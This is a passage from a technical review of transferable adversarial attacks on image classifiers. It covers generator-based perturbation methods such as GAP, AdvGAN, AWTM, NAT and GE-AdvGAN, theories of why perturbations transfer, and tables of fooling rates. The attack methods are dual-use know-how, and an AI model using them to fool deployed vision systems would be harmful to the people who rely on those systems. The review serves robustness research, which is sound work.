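| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.75% | 99.44% | 52.64% |
| ResNet-152 | paintings | 86.95% | 85.88% | 98.03% |
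| ResNet-152 | comics | 88.94% | 88.84% | 94.18% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 95.40% | 93.26% | 99.02% |

Here ResNet-152 is a much better surrogate than VGG-16, whereas GAP transferred better from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 than the other way round. Nearly all the improvement over GAP is from ResNet-152 to VGG-16, where the rate rose from 31.9% to between 87% and 95%. From VGG-16 to ResNet-152, GAP reached 52.2% and the new generator reached 52.64% when trained on ImageNet, even though it was allowed to change the image more in total.

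The relativistic loss accounts for little of this. With ordinary cross-entropy, the generator trained against ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 79.21% of the time, 47 percentage points more than GAP's pattern did. Other possible causes include the larger budget, the clipping step, the training images and the new generator's use of a different perturbation for each image.

The last of these also affects the paper's comparisons. Naseer and colleagues call their attack "instance-agnostic" and compare it with methods that add a single universal pattern to every image. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that the label doesn't quite fit, because the generator still computes a separate perturbation for each image. The comparison favours the generator, but not in every case. At the same pixel budget, the pattern from *Universal adversarial perturbations* transferred from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 63.4% of the time,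 better than any of the three generators trained against VGG-16. From ResNet-152 to VGG-16, it transferred only 47.0% of the time. GAP showed the same asymmetry, but this result is under a pixel budget, so the choice of norm is unlikely to explain the reversal.

The new generator also fooled its own surrogate more often. When both were trained against VGG-16, with a budget of 7, GAP's image-specific perturbations fooled it 66.9% of the time, compared with 98.57% for a generator trained on ImageNet by the new method. Some of the better transfer may reflect better training.

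In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) repeated the attack with other surrogates and the same budget of 10, training each generator for one pass through ImageNet. They report the classifier's accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

| Target | No attack | Generator trained against VGG-16 | Generator trained against DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|
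| VGG-16 | 70.14% | 0.40% | 7.26% |
| VGG-19 | 70.95% | 0.77% | 7.91% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.61% | 36.27% | 6.46% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.34% | 51.05% | 15.56% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.22% | 38.89% | 5.13% |
| Inception-v3 | 76.19% | 54.02% | 43.78% |

Transfer remains asymmetric. VGG-16 is an excellent surrogate for VGG-19 but a poor one for the other classifiers, while DenseNet-169 works well as a surrogate against several families. Inception-v3 was the most resistant to both generators.

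With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, a generator trained on paintings fooled Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and a later version of ResNet-152 on between 98.9% and 99.8% of 1,000 test images. None of these three classifiers had a defence, and the attack did noticeably worse on adversarially trained classifiers.

Newer architectures are also harder to fool. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which also used a budget of 16, the attack succeeded 96% to 99% of the time against four undefended convolutional networks. Against four vision transformers, its success rate ranged from 38.3% on ViT, the original design, to 91.6% on Visformer.

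Targeted transfer is a different matter. For a targeted attack with chosen class $t$, Naseer and colleagues minimise

$$\mathrm{CE}(a', t) + \mathrm{CE}(a, y).$$

The second term depends only on the clean image and the frozen surrogate, so it contributes nothing to the generator's gradient, and the generator is in effect trained with ordinary cross-entropy for the chosen class. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) compares this attack and GAP with a generator trained to match distributions rather than class labels. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 and a VGG-16 trained on stylised images as the target, the new generator's targeted success rate was more than double that of either older attack.

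### Paintings as training images, X-rays as a surrogate

The abstract of *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* gives success rates of up to about 99% for generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images. But the experiments don't show that an attacker who knows nothing about ImageNet can fool ImageNet classifiers almost every time.

The fooling rates near 99% at a perturbation budget of 10 come from generators trained on paintings or comics, but against VGG-16 or another ImageNet classifier. This surrogate classifier had the same training data and classes as the target, and in the highest results it was the target itself or a closely related model. The code page, *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations"*, offers trained generators for four surrogates, all of them ImageNet classifiers.

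These results do show that the generator's training images hardly matter if the surrogate is good. When the generator was trained against VGG-16, paintings and comics worked about as well as ImageNet photographs. When it was trained against ResNet-152, they did six to eight points worse than the photographs on VGG-16. An attacker who can download an ImageNet classifier therefore doesn't need the ImageNet photographs.

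For the harder, cross-domain case, Naseer and colleagues used the chest X-ray classifier ChexNet as the surrogate. The table shows fooling rates on ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 10.

| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
| Generator trained on chest X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
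| Generator trained on comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |

The fooling rates range from 21% to 48%, compared with 17% to 24% for noise. An attacker limited to an X-ray surrogate and X-ray training images beat noise by about 17 percentage points on VGG-19 but by less than four on the other two networks. The surrogate, ChexNet, is a DenseNet-121 like one of those two, so having the target's architecture did not help here.

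Comics and paintings worked better than X-rays for training the generator, even though the surrogate classifier had been trained on X-rays. Naseer and colleagues point out that X-rays have little texture, which ImageNet classifiers rely on heavily. But the collections also differ in size (about 10,000 X-rays, 50,000 comics and 80,000 paintings), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of texture.

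Larger budgets give higher fooling rates. In their conclusion, Naseer and colleagues cite rates of about 88% and 72% for attackers who don't know the target's data or classes. Those rates come from a budget of 32, at which noise alone changes 61.07% of VGG-19's labels, 47.21% of ResNet-50's and 39.90% of DenseNet-121's. On VGG-19, the X-ray generator's lead over noise was about 28 points at a budget of 16 and 27 at a budget of 32, so doubling the budget helped noise about as much as it helped the generator. On the other two networks, the lead grew from about nine points to between 15 and 20.

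Zhang and colleagues call the strength of this cross-domain transfer "moderate" and suggest that small training collections may limit it. They then considered the reverse case, in which a generator trained with ImageNet and its classifiers attacks a classifier for some other task. This case is more practical because an attacker can easily get ImageNet and its classifiers. The table shows how well the attack by Naseer and colleagues worked in this setting, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a budget of 10.

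| Target task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 93.78% | 66.47% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 74.27% | 39.30% |
| STL-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 77.59% | 69.81% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.03% | 88.09% |
| Birds, cars and aircraft, average of nine classifiers | 90.85% | 57.36% |

The attacker knows nothing about the target's data, classes or architecture. The attack still lowers accuracy, but far less than on ImageNet, where the same kind of generator leaves some networks below 10% accuracy. The STL-10 and SVHN classifiers lost the least accuracy, about eight points each. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a loss computed on the surrogate's final scores, such as the relativistic loss, ties the generator too closely to the surrogate's classes. They instead train the generator to disrupt an intermediate layer.

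### An attack that names no target

In *Generating adversarial examples without specifying a target model*, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe a GAN attack called AWTM ("Attack Without a Target Model"). They argue that most attacks must query the target, and that sending many queries is easy to detect. Their attacker sends no queries and knows only the target's training data, so they call the attack grey-box.

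Training the generator still involves a classifier, a "random classifier" with two versions of its convolutional block and two of its fully connected block. For each batch of images, it uses one version of each block, chosen at random, which gives four possible networks. The attacker trains this classifier on the target's training data before training the generator.

By the definition used here, the random classifier is a surrogate, or four surrogates that share parts. Yang and colleagues write that the term "transfer attack" doesn't apply to AWTM because it never specifies a target. But its adversarial examples still have to transfer from the classifier used to train the generator to one that wasn't. Naseer and colleagues call this setting black-box, meaning that the attacker doesn't know the architecture of the classifier under attack but has a surrogate trained on the same distribution.

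The rest of the system resembles AdvGAN. An encoder compresses the image into a short vector, and the generator builds a complete adversarial image from that vector. The generator's loss has the same three kinds of terms as AdvGAN's, and the fooling term comes from the randomly chosen classifier. Choosing the classifier at random is meant to stop the generator from learning the quirks of one decision boundary.

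Yang and colleagues tested AWTM on three classifiers per dataset. They also trained AdvGAN on each classifier in turn and tested it on the other two, which gives two transfer rates for every target.

| Target | AdvGAN trained on the other two classifiers | AWTM | AdvGAN trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 55.28%, 54.71% | 81.78% | 98.21% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 43.33%, 70.58% | 77.77% | 98.58% |
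| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 8.85%, 16.72% | 38.49% | 61.06% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.26%, 83.92% | 87.99% | 90.52% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 72.33%, 87.12% | 75.15% | 91.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 63.71%, 64.77% | 76.35% | 93.03% |

AWTM had a higher transfer rate than AdvGAN in 11 of 12 comparisons. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would apparently do better to train against several networks than to guess one. The experiment doesn't prove this, because AWTM also uses a different encoder and GAN loss, and Yang and colleagues didn't test it with a fixed classifier.

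The success rates against the fully connected network probably include mistakes that it would have made without an attack. It mislabels 17.2% of ordinary digits, and the weakest transfer attack in the study had a success rate of 17.94% against it. On CIFAR-10, the much simpler FGSM beat AWTM in all six transfer tests, with success rates between 85.98% and 90.30%.

The attacks also had no common limit on perturbation size. FGSM had a fixed limit on how much it could change each pixel, while AWTM and AdvGAN had only a penalty on the distance from the original image. On MNIST, giving more weight to AWTM's fooling term raised its success rate, but too much weight made the images worse and the training less stable. AWTM's lead over AdvGAN could therefore be partly due to larger changes to the images.

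## Why would a perturbation learned on one classifier fool another?

Classifiers trained on similar data seem to learn the same predictive but fragile patterns, so a perturbation that exploits those patterns in one classifier also works on others. Controlled experiments support this explanation, but they used attacks that compute each perturbation separately. Explanations of why perturbations made by generators transfer well are still largely conjecture.

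### Similar gradients and decision boundaries

The simplest explanation is geometric. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss with respect to the image. An attacker who moves the image a small distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by roughly

$$\epsilon \, \|g_t\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The attack should therefore transfer best if the target is sensitive to small changes and its gradient points in a similar direction to the surrogate's. Demontis and colleagues use both quantities to predict transfer. They add a third, which is how much the surrogate's loss on the altered image varies when they retrain the surrogate on a different sample of data. If it varies a lot, the attack may have found a peak in the loss that the target doesn't share.

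On ImageNet, however, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different classifiers were almost at right angles, even though untargeted adversarial examples transferred between them. This doesn't fully rule out similar gradients as an explanation for transfer. In an image with 150,000 values, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically under 0.003, so a cosine of 0.03 would be close to zero but about ten times what chance would give.

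Liu and colleagues also compared decision boundaries. They changed a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it. The regions in which each of five networks still gave the correct label nearly coincided. VGG-16's region had a small hole that the others lacked, so a small perturbation could fool VGG-16 alone, while a larger one would fool all five networks.

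The same map suggests why targeted attacks rarely transfer. Each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the whole map, and the networks gave different wrong labels far from the original image. But the map covers only one photograph and two directions, so it illustrates the explanation without proving it.

Two later studies found that transfer depends on the shape of the surrogate's loss as well as the surrogate's similarity to the target. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) tested surrogates at different stages of training. The results didn't match predictions based on gradient similarity alone, which implied that some surrogates would transfer better after more training. Stopping training early gave a simpler loss with fewer local peaks where an attack could get stuck. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) likewise treats transfer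 as depending on both the smoothness of the surrogate's loss and the similarity between the two models' gradients.

### Shared fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a reason why separately trained classifiers would agree in the first place. They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

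$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho > 0,$$

and robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature is fragile if it helps to classify ordinary images but an attacker can cancel or reverse it. Standard training rewards a classifier for using every useful feature, fragile or not, so classifiers trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same features.

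To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a different class $t$, then changed its label to $t$. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, it got 63.3% right when they picked $t$ at random, and 43.7% when they used one fixed wrong class for each original class. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

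The lower figure is the stronger evidence. With fixed pairs, the features that people can see consistently pointed to the wrong class, so a classifier that relied on them would have done worse than guessing. The trained classifier must therefore have learned from the perturbations.

The researchers then trained five architectures on a set of this kind made with ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from it were also easier to fool with ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is only a correlation across five architectures, but Ilyas and colleagues also cite a test by Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that didn't transfer. A new classifier learned nothing useful from those perturbations, as the explanation predicts. They also show that some adversarial examples don't depend on fragile features.

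The two kinds of feature may not be as separate as these definitions suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that they are entangled, so a perturbation that looks like noise can still be related to features that people recognise.

Work on generators also gives indirect evidence that similarity between classifiers affects transfer. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, transfer between networks of the same family became harder as the difference in their sizes grew, whether the surrogate was smaller or larger, so how hard the target was to fool wasn't the only factor. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) also found that transfer depended on the pair of classifiers and was strongly associated with shared pretraining. The study didn't measure gradients or internal features, so its explanation for the pattern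 is an inference.

### A controlled test with small networks

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled how similar two networks were and measured the effect on transfer. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. A change meant to affect one feature then also affects others.

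Their simplest networks multiply the input by a matrix $W_e$ to get a few internal values, then compute a score for each class $c$ from those values with a weight vector $w_c$. The most efficient perturbation for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

If a second network's internal arrangement is a rotated copy of the first's, the rotation cancels out of this formula and the best perturbation is the same. Transfer therefore depends on the angles between the class directions, which correlations in the training data help determine.

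The researchers trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of artificial data:

| Correlations in the training data | Internal arrangement across networks | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | varies widely | 5% |
| Between pairs of classes | partly the same | 33% |
| Across all classes | almost identical | 98% |

With as many internal dimensions as classes, the overlap disappeared, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at all.

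This is the most direct test of why attacks transfer, but it used very simple networks. Stevinson and colleagues showed that vision transformers trained as image classifiers from different starting points develop similar overlaps, and that these overlaps predict the structure of attacks. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though other causes are possible.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same function with different internal representations. Any change to the input has the same effect on both networks' outputs, but a change made directly to one network's internal values usually won't work on the other. Generators alter the input, so their perturbations can transfer even if the two networks' internal values don't match.

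### One pattern for many images

An attack that optimises each image separately can exploit any quirk of the surrogate near that image. A generator uses the same weights for thousands of images, which favours perturbations that work on most of them. A common argument is that these perturbations transfer better because they overfit less to the surrogate.

Generators often learn a single pattern. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, studied generators trained to disrupt a middle layer of VGG-16 and found that each added nearly the same pattern to every image. For one such attack, LTP, the pattern was a texture of small circles. It strongly changed one of the layer's 512 channels and hardly affected 424 (83%). The eight channels it changed most all responded to circular textures.

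Nakka and Alahi conclude that the attack transfers only if the target also relies on this texture. Generators they trained to disrupt individual channels transferred better, which fits their explanation. Their explanation also exposes a gap in the argument about overfitting, because a pattern that works on many images need not work on many classifiers. It could exploit a weakness that affects every image in VGG-16 but that another network lacks.

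In *Regional Homogeneity*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2019) attribute the repetition to underfitting. They trained a module to turn a surrogate's gradients into perturbations. It had only 12 parameters plus two for each region of the image, too few to adapt to each of the 5,000 or more training images, so it produced nearly the same perturbation for all of them. The resulting universal pattern transferred to nine defended classifiers better on average than several attacks that tailor the perturbation to each image. But the module also made the perturbation more uniform within each region, which could explain the better transfer. Underfitting is a less convincing explanation for repetition in a full generator, which has far more parameters.

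Comparisons between generators and per-image attacks usually also change the loss and the training data, so they show that some generators transfer better, but not that training on many images is the reason.

### What happens as a generator trains for longer

Training a generator for longer against one classifier can make it better at fooling some classifiers and worse at fooling others. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on paintings against a surrogate, Inception-v3, and tested it on two versions of Inception-ResNet-v2. Over ten passes through the paintings, the fooling rate rose on the ordinary version and fell on the adversarially trained one. They report similar behaviour for other classifiers. If the generator were gradually overfitting to its surrogate, longer training should eventually make it worse at fooling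 every other classifier.

The perturbations also changed during training, from smooth patterns to ones with strong local detail. Naseer and colleagues conclude that ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers rely on different features. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which adversarial training makes a classifier rely less on fragile features. A generator that gets better at exploiting those features would then fool ordinary classifiers more often and adversarially trained ones less often.

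The effect of blurring the generator's output supports the link with fine detail. With a budget of 16, a light blur raised the fooling rate from 64.8% to 75.9% on the adversarially trained network and lowered it from 99.8% to 97.6% on the ordinary one. The generator was the same, so the blur must have caused the difference.

However, neither result shows that the two classifiers use different features. Naseer and colleagues also suggest that the generator moves towards the kinds of perturbation used in the network's adversarial training. The network could have learned to resist those patterns while still relying on other fragile features.

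### Adversarial Example Games

To produce examples that transfer, *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) trains a generator against the classifier that is hardest to fool in a whole class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all networks with a certain architecture. The attacker cannot query the target but knows $\mathcal{F}$ and has data similar to the target's training data. Under several definitions, knowing the architecture makes this a grey-box attack.

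The generator $g$ receives an image $x$, its true label $y$ and random noise $z$, and must keep the change within the budget. It plays the game

$$\max_{g} \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(g(x, y, z)), y)\right].$$

The generator learns to raise the classifier's loss, while the classifier learns to label the altered images correctly. Unlike a GAN, this setup has no discriminator. In practice, Bose and colleagues also train the classifier on ordinary images so that it remains a realistic stand-in for the target.

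Their main theorem states that the maximum and minimum can swap places without changing the value of the game, if four conditions hold:

- The loss is convex, as cross-entropy is.
- The measure of distance between images is convex.
- The generator can represent any function that respects the budget.
- The class $\mathcal{F}$ is convex, so that averaging the outputs of two of its classifiers gives another member of the class.

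After the swap, the attacker sees the classifier before choosing the attack. The value of the game is then the loss of the most robust classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ under an attack made specifically for it. The theorem therefore guarantees that a single generator, trained without access to the target, can cause at least this much expected loss on every classifier in $\mathcal{F}$.

The guarantee concerns average loss, not attack success rate, and it is weak if $\mathcal{F}$ contains a very robust classifier. It also doesn't cover the networks used in the experiments. Averaging two networks generally produces a larger network, so networks with a fixed architecture don't form a convex class. Bose and colleagues say they haven't proved the result for neural networks, though they argue that such networks come close to meeting the conditions.

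For linear classifiers with two classes, they can calculate the best generator exactly. If $w^*$ is the weight vector of the most robust classifier and has no zero entries, the generator outputs

$$g^*(x, y) = x - y\,\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w^*).$$

Every image in a class gets the same perturbation. At least for these simple classifiers, repeating one pattern is the best strategy, so the repetition doesn't mean that training has failed.

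The table compares Adversarial Example Games (AEG) with the best competing gradient attack on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The ordinary target classifiers with a different architecture mislabelled about 7% to 13% of the images without any attack.

| Surrogate and target | AEG | Best gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both ResNet-18, separate training data | 87.0% | 84.0% |
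| ResNet-18 to VGG-16 | 93.8% | 77.4% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-18 | 96.1% | 64.5% |
| Wide ResNet to VGG-16, first version of AEG | 40.8% | 69.1% |
| Wide ResNet to VGG-16, new version of AEG | 86.2% | 69.1% |
| Both Wide ResNet | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Adversarially trained target | 21.6% | 17.2% |

AEG's advantage was largest when the surrogate and target had different architectures. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this case if $\mathcal{F}$ contains only the surrogate's architecture. The two results for transfer from Wide ResNet to VGG-16 show how much the outcome depended on the implementation. Neither kind of attack had much effect on the adversarially trained target, which already mislabelled 12.9% of ordinary images.

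The experiments don't establish that the game itself causes the better transfer. Bose and colleagues got their strongest attacks by giving the classifier extra adversarial training, so the benefit may come from using a more robust surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained surrogates consistently produce more transferable examples, even without such a game. The paper suggests that these surrogates rely on more meaningful parts of the image, while ordinary ones rely on small areas specific to each model. Its evidence for this explanation is maps of which pixels influenced the predictions, and it didn't test the explanation by changing only which parts of the image the surrogate relied on.

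### A bound based on disagreement

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, prove a bound that doesn't require a convex class of classifiers. With high probability, a targeted attack's error on the target is at most the sum of three terms:

- its error on the surrogate
- the largest disagreement on the generated images between any two classifiers that perform well on the task
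- a small statistical term.

Suppose an attack fails on the surrogate 5% of the time, and no two good classifiers disagree on more than 20% of the generated images. Ignoring the small term in the bound, the attack fails on the target at most 25% of the time. But if some pair of good classifiers disagrees on 95% of the images, the bound rises to 100%, so the attack could fail every time.

An attacker can't check every good classifier to find the largest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues estimate it by training two networks to disagree on the generated images, but other classifiers could disagree more.

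## Which changes to training make a generator transfer better?

The clearest gains have come from changing which part of the surrogate the generator is trained to disrupt. In a test on 41 ImageNet classifiers, a generator trained to disrupt a single channel in one layer of VGG-16 changed 61% of the labels on average, compared with 46% for the best earlier attack in the test and 38% for GAP. Changes to the generator's gradients and to the surrogate have also improved transfer a lot, although some of the comparisons use weak baselines. Making an unseen classifier predict a chosen class remains much harder than changing its label to any other class.

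### Attacking features instead of scores

GAP and the 2019 attack by Naseer and colleagues compute their losses from the surrogate's final scores. LTP and the attack from *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, known as BIA, use a middle layer instead. A convolutional layer outputs many channels, each a grid of numbers that shows where in the image a certain pattern appears. If $f_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ for an image $x$, and $x'$ is the perturbed image, LTP trains the generator to increase

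$$\|f_l(x) - f_l(x')\|_2^2,$$

while BIA trains it to reduce the cosine similarity

$$\frac{f_l(x) \cdot f_l(x')}{\|f_l(x)\| \, \|f_l(x')\|}.$$

Neither LTP's loss nor BIA's needs labels. If a layer outputs two values, and they change from (3, 4) to (6, 8), LTP's squared distance is 25, but BIA's similarity stays at 1 because doubling both values doesn't change the output's direction.

Nakka and Alahi compared these attacks with their own method, NAT, on 41 ImageNet classifiers, far more than earlier studies had used. VGG-16 was the surrogate and the budget was 10. They also tested nine classifiers of bird species, aircraft types or car models, which averaged 90.81% accuracy before the attack. The first four columns of figures show average fooling rates, and the last shows the accuracy of those nine classifiers after the attack.

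| Attack | 16 convolutional networks | 7 transformers | 18 hybrid or efficient networks | All 41 | Accuracy left, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP (scores) | 59.2% | 16.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% | 69.78% |
| Naseer and colleagues (scores) | 60.9% | 17.9% | 34.2% | 41.8% | 70.67% |
| BIA (middle layer) | 64.8% | 18.9% | 32.7% | 42.9% | 50.93% |
| LTP (middle layer) | 71.5% | 15.5% | 35.4% | 46.1% | 50.06% |
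| NAT, one try | 84.0% | 25.0% | 53.6% | 60.6% | 40.94% |
| NAT, up to 10 tries | 93.9% | 44.9% | 74.1% | 76.8% | 17.97% |
| NAT, up to 40 tries | 96.2% | 53.5% | 79.1% | 81.4% | 12.38% |

Moving the loss to a middle layer helped only a little on ImageNet, where BIA beat Naseer and colleagues' attack by one point and LTP beat it by four. On the other tasks, it lowered the classifiers' accuracy by a further 20 points. This fits the idea that a loss on the final scores makes the generator depend on the surrogate's classes. Bird and car classifiers don't share those classes, but they may well respond to the same stripes and textures.

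The four older attacks each averaged at most 19% on the transformers. In Naseer and colleagues' tests with the same budget, random noise did about as well against convolutional networks.

### One channel at a time

LTP's squared distance rewards a generator for concentrating its effect on a few channels, because a channel that changes by 10 adds as much to the loss as 100 channels that each change by 1. This may be why LTP's generator mainly affected the few channels that respond to circular textures. The loss also doesn't give extra weight to channels that matter to other classifiers.

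NAT, short for Neuron Attack for Transferability, makes the choice of channel explicit. It applies LTP's loss to a single channel $j$,

$$\|f_l^j(x) - f_l^j(x')\|_2^2,$$

and compares the results for all 512 channels of the layer:

1. Train one generator for each channel on about 3% of the ImageNet training images. This takes 15 minutes per generator, or 128 hours in total.
2. Test all 512 generators on another classifier, DenseNet-121, and rank them by how well they transfer.
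3. Train the best 40 on the full training set.

With one try per image, the attacker uses only the generator that ranked first. That generator beat all four older attacks on 38 of the 41 classifiers. The exceptions were AlexNet and two versions of ViT, where the differences were about one point or less.

NAT gets some help from a second classifier in its ranking, DenseNet-121, which is also one of the 41 targets. LTP and BIA also needed a second classifier, to choose their layer. When Nakka and Alahi ranked the channels on VGG-16 alone, the average fooling rates fell by less than two points. But this test allowed 40 tries per image, so the exact order of the generators hardly mattered, and the result doesn't show how well the first-ranked generator would have done without DenseNet-121.

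Better ways of choosing the generator could also raise the one-try rate, because on 23 of the 41 targets, a generator that wasn't ranked first had the highest fooling rate.

### What ten queries add

An attacker who can query the target can try the 40 generators in turn until the predicted label changes. The attacker needs only the predicted label and doesn't retrain anything. Unlike MalGAN's queries, these queries are made after training.

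Ten tries raised the average fooling rate from 60.6% to 76.8%, and the benefit levelled off after about 20 tries. An image counts as fooled if any try succeeds, so some of the increase comes from having more chances. The older attacks had only one try each, so a fairer comparison would give them ten as well, for instance by training ten LTP generators on different layers or surrogates.

The transformer results suggest that Nakka and Alahi's generators overlap considerably in the images on which they succeed, although they conclude that the generators complement each other. If ten generators each fooled a classifier on 25% of images, independently of one another, at least one would succeed on 94% of images, but the actual rate was 44.9%. The later generators may be weaker than the first, but most of the generators apparently fail on many of the same images.

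### Adding a term for the first layer

In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2021), Hashemi, Bär and colleagues focused on the first layer because different networks resemble each other most there. On a scale where 1 means identical, they measured a similarity of 0.57 between the average feature maps of VGG-16 and ResNet-152 in the first layer, and only 0.01 by the fifth.

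They took GAP's method for universal perturbations and added a term that rewards strong activity in the first layer. The generator learns to reduce

$$-\alpha \, \mathrm{CE}(f(x'), y) - (1 - \alpha) \log \|A_1(x')\|_2,$$

where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy for the true class $y$ and $A_1(x')$ is the average of the surrogate's first-layer feature maps. They set $\alpha$ at 0.7. The table shows fooling rates with a budget of 10, including the researchers' own results for GAP.

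| Surrogate | Target | GAP | With the first-layer term |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 79.14% | 86.67% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 30.32% | 36.34% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 70.45% | 86.19% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 70.38% | 82.36% |

The new generator transferred better in all four cases, by 6 to 16 points. The first-layer term may not be responsible, since the cross-entropy part of the loss also lacks GAP's logarithm. Hashemi and colleagues varied $\alpha$, but they measured the effect on the surrogate itself. Cross-entropy alone fooled four networks 84.7% of the time on average, the first-layer term alone 7.0%, and the chosen mixture 91.3%. Most of the mixture's gain over cross-entropy alone came from VGG-19, where the rate rose from 71.9% to 93.8%. The new generator may therefore transfer better partly because it fools its surrogate more reliably.

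### Editing the generator's gradients

During training, AdvGAN's generator learns from two gradients multiplied together. The first tells it how the fooling loss changes with each pixel of the altered image, and the second how each pixel changes with the generator's weights. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GE-AdvGAN*, replace the first gradient and leave the discriminator and the other losses as they were. For each altered image, they:

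1. make ten copies and add random noise to each;
2. use the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each copy as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and multiply the strength of every wave by a random number centred on 1;
3. turn the copies back into images and average the surrogate's gradients on them;
4. keep only the sign of the average for each pixel, which gives a pattern $s$ of plus and minus ones.

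The fooling loss for a batch of $B$ images then becomes

$$-\frac{1}{B} \sum (x + G(x)) \cdot s,$$

with $s$ held constant, so that training moves every pixel in the direction that should raise the classifier's loss. The formula in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would reverse the attack.

Zhu and colleagues reason that classifiers differ in how sensitive they are to coarse and fine detail. A direction that raises the loss on all ten copies depends less on one surrogate's sensitivities.

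Jin and colleagues generalised the method as GE-AdvGAN+, which can use the gradients of 12 existing attacks. The best version, GE-AdvGAN++, takes its gradients from FSPS, an attack that combines similar frequency changes with a search for stationary points of the loss. The table compares attack success rates on 1,000 photographs at a perturbation budget of 16. The averages cover the unseen classifiers, three of which were adversarially trained.

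| Surrogate | AdvGAN on the surrogate itself | AdvGAN, unseen targets | GE-AdvGAN, unseen targets | GE-AdvGAN++, unseen targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 54.7% | 37.6% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Inception-v4 | 74.3% | 39.8% | 77.1% | 78.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 33.4% | 23.0% | 73.9% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 34.3% | 26.1% | 76.5% | 77.7% |
| MaxViT-T | not given | 7.9% | 48.7% | 69.0% |

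These are very large gains, but the AdvGAN baseline was weak even with full access, fooling its own surrogate only 33% to 74% of the time. In the original experiments, AdvGAN succeeded in all 100 targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a perturbation limit about a sixth as large. Here it changed pixel values by about 15 on average when the limit was 16, so small perturbations don't explain its weakness. Its generators had apparently learned ineffective directions, so much of GE-AdvGAN's lead may come from fixing a training failure.

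The frequency step may explain only part of the gains. Unlike AdvGAN's fooling loss, the sign pattern keeps pushing every pixel equally hard after the attack has succeeded. Jin and colleagues tried the framework with gradients from BIM and PGD, two ordinary iterative attacks that don't alter frequencies, and it transferred much better than either attack alone.

Zhu and colleagues got clearly worse results when they made the random changes to the wave patterns smaller, so the frequency step seems to contribute. Both papers describe a single set of 1,000 photographs, and the generators may have trained on the images used to test them.

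GE-AdvGAN++ improved on GE-AdvGAN by 5.9 points on average, mostly because of a gain of about 20 points with one surrogate, MaxViT-T, which combines transformer and convolutional layers. The gains with the other surrogates were between one and six points. Gradients from attacks on important internal features, such as NAA, worked less well. Within the framework, they transferred slightly worse than the original attacks with convolutional surrogates, and much worse with MaxViT-T.

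### Choosing the surrogate

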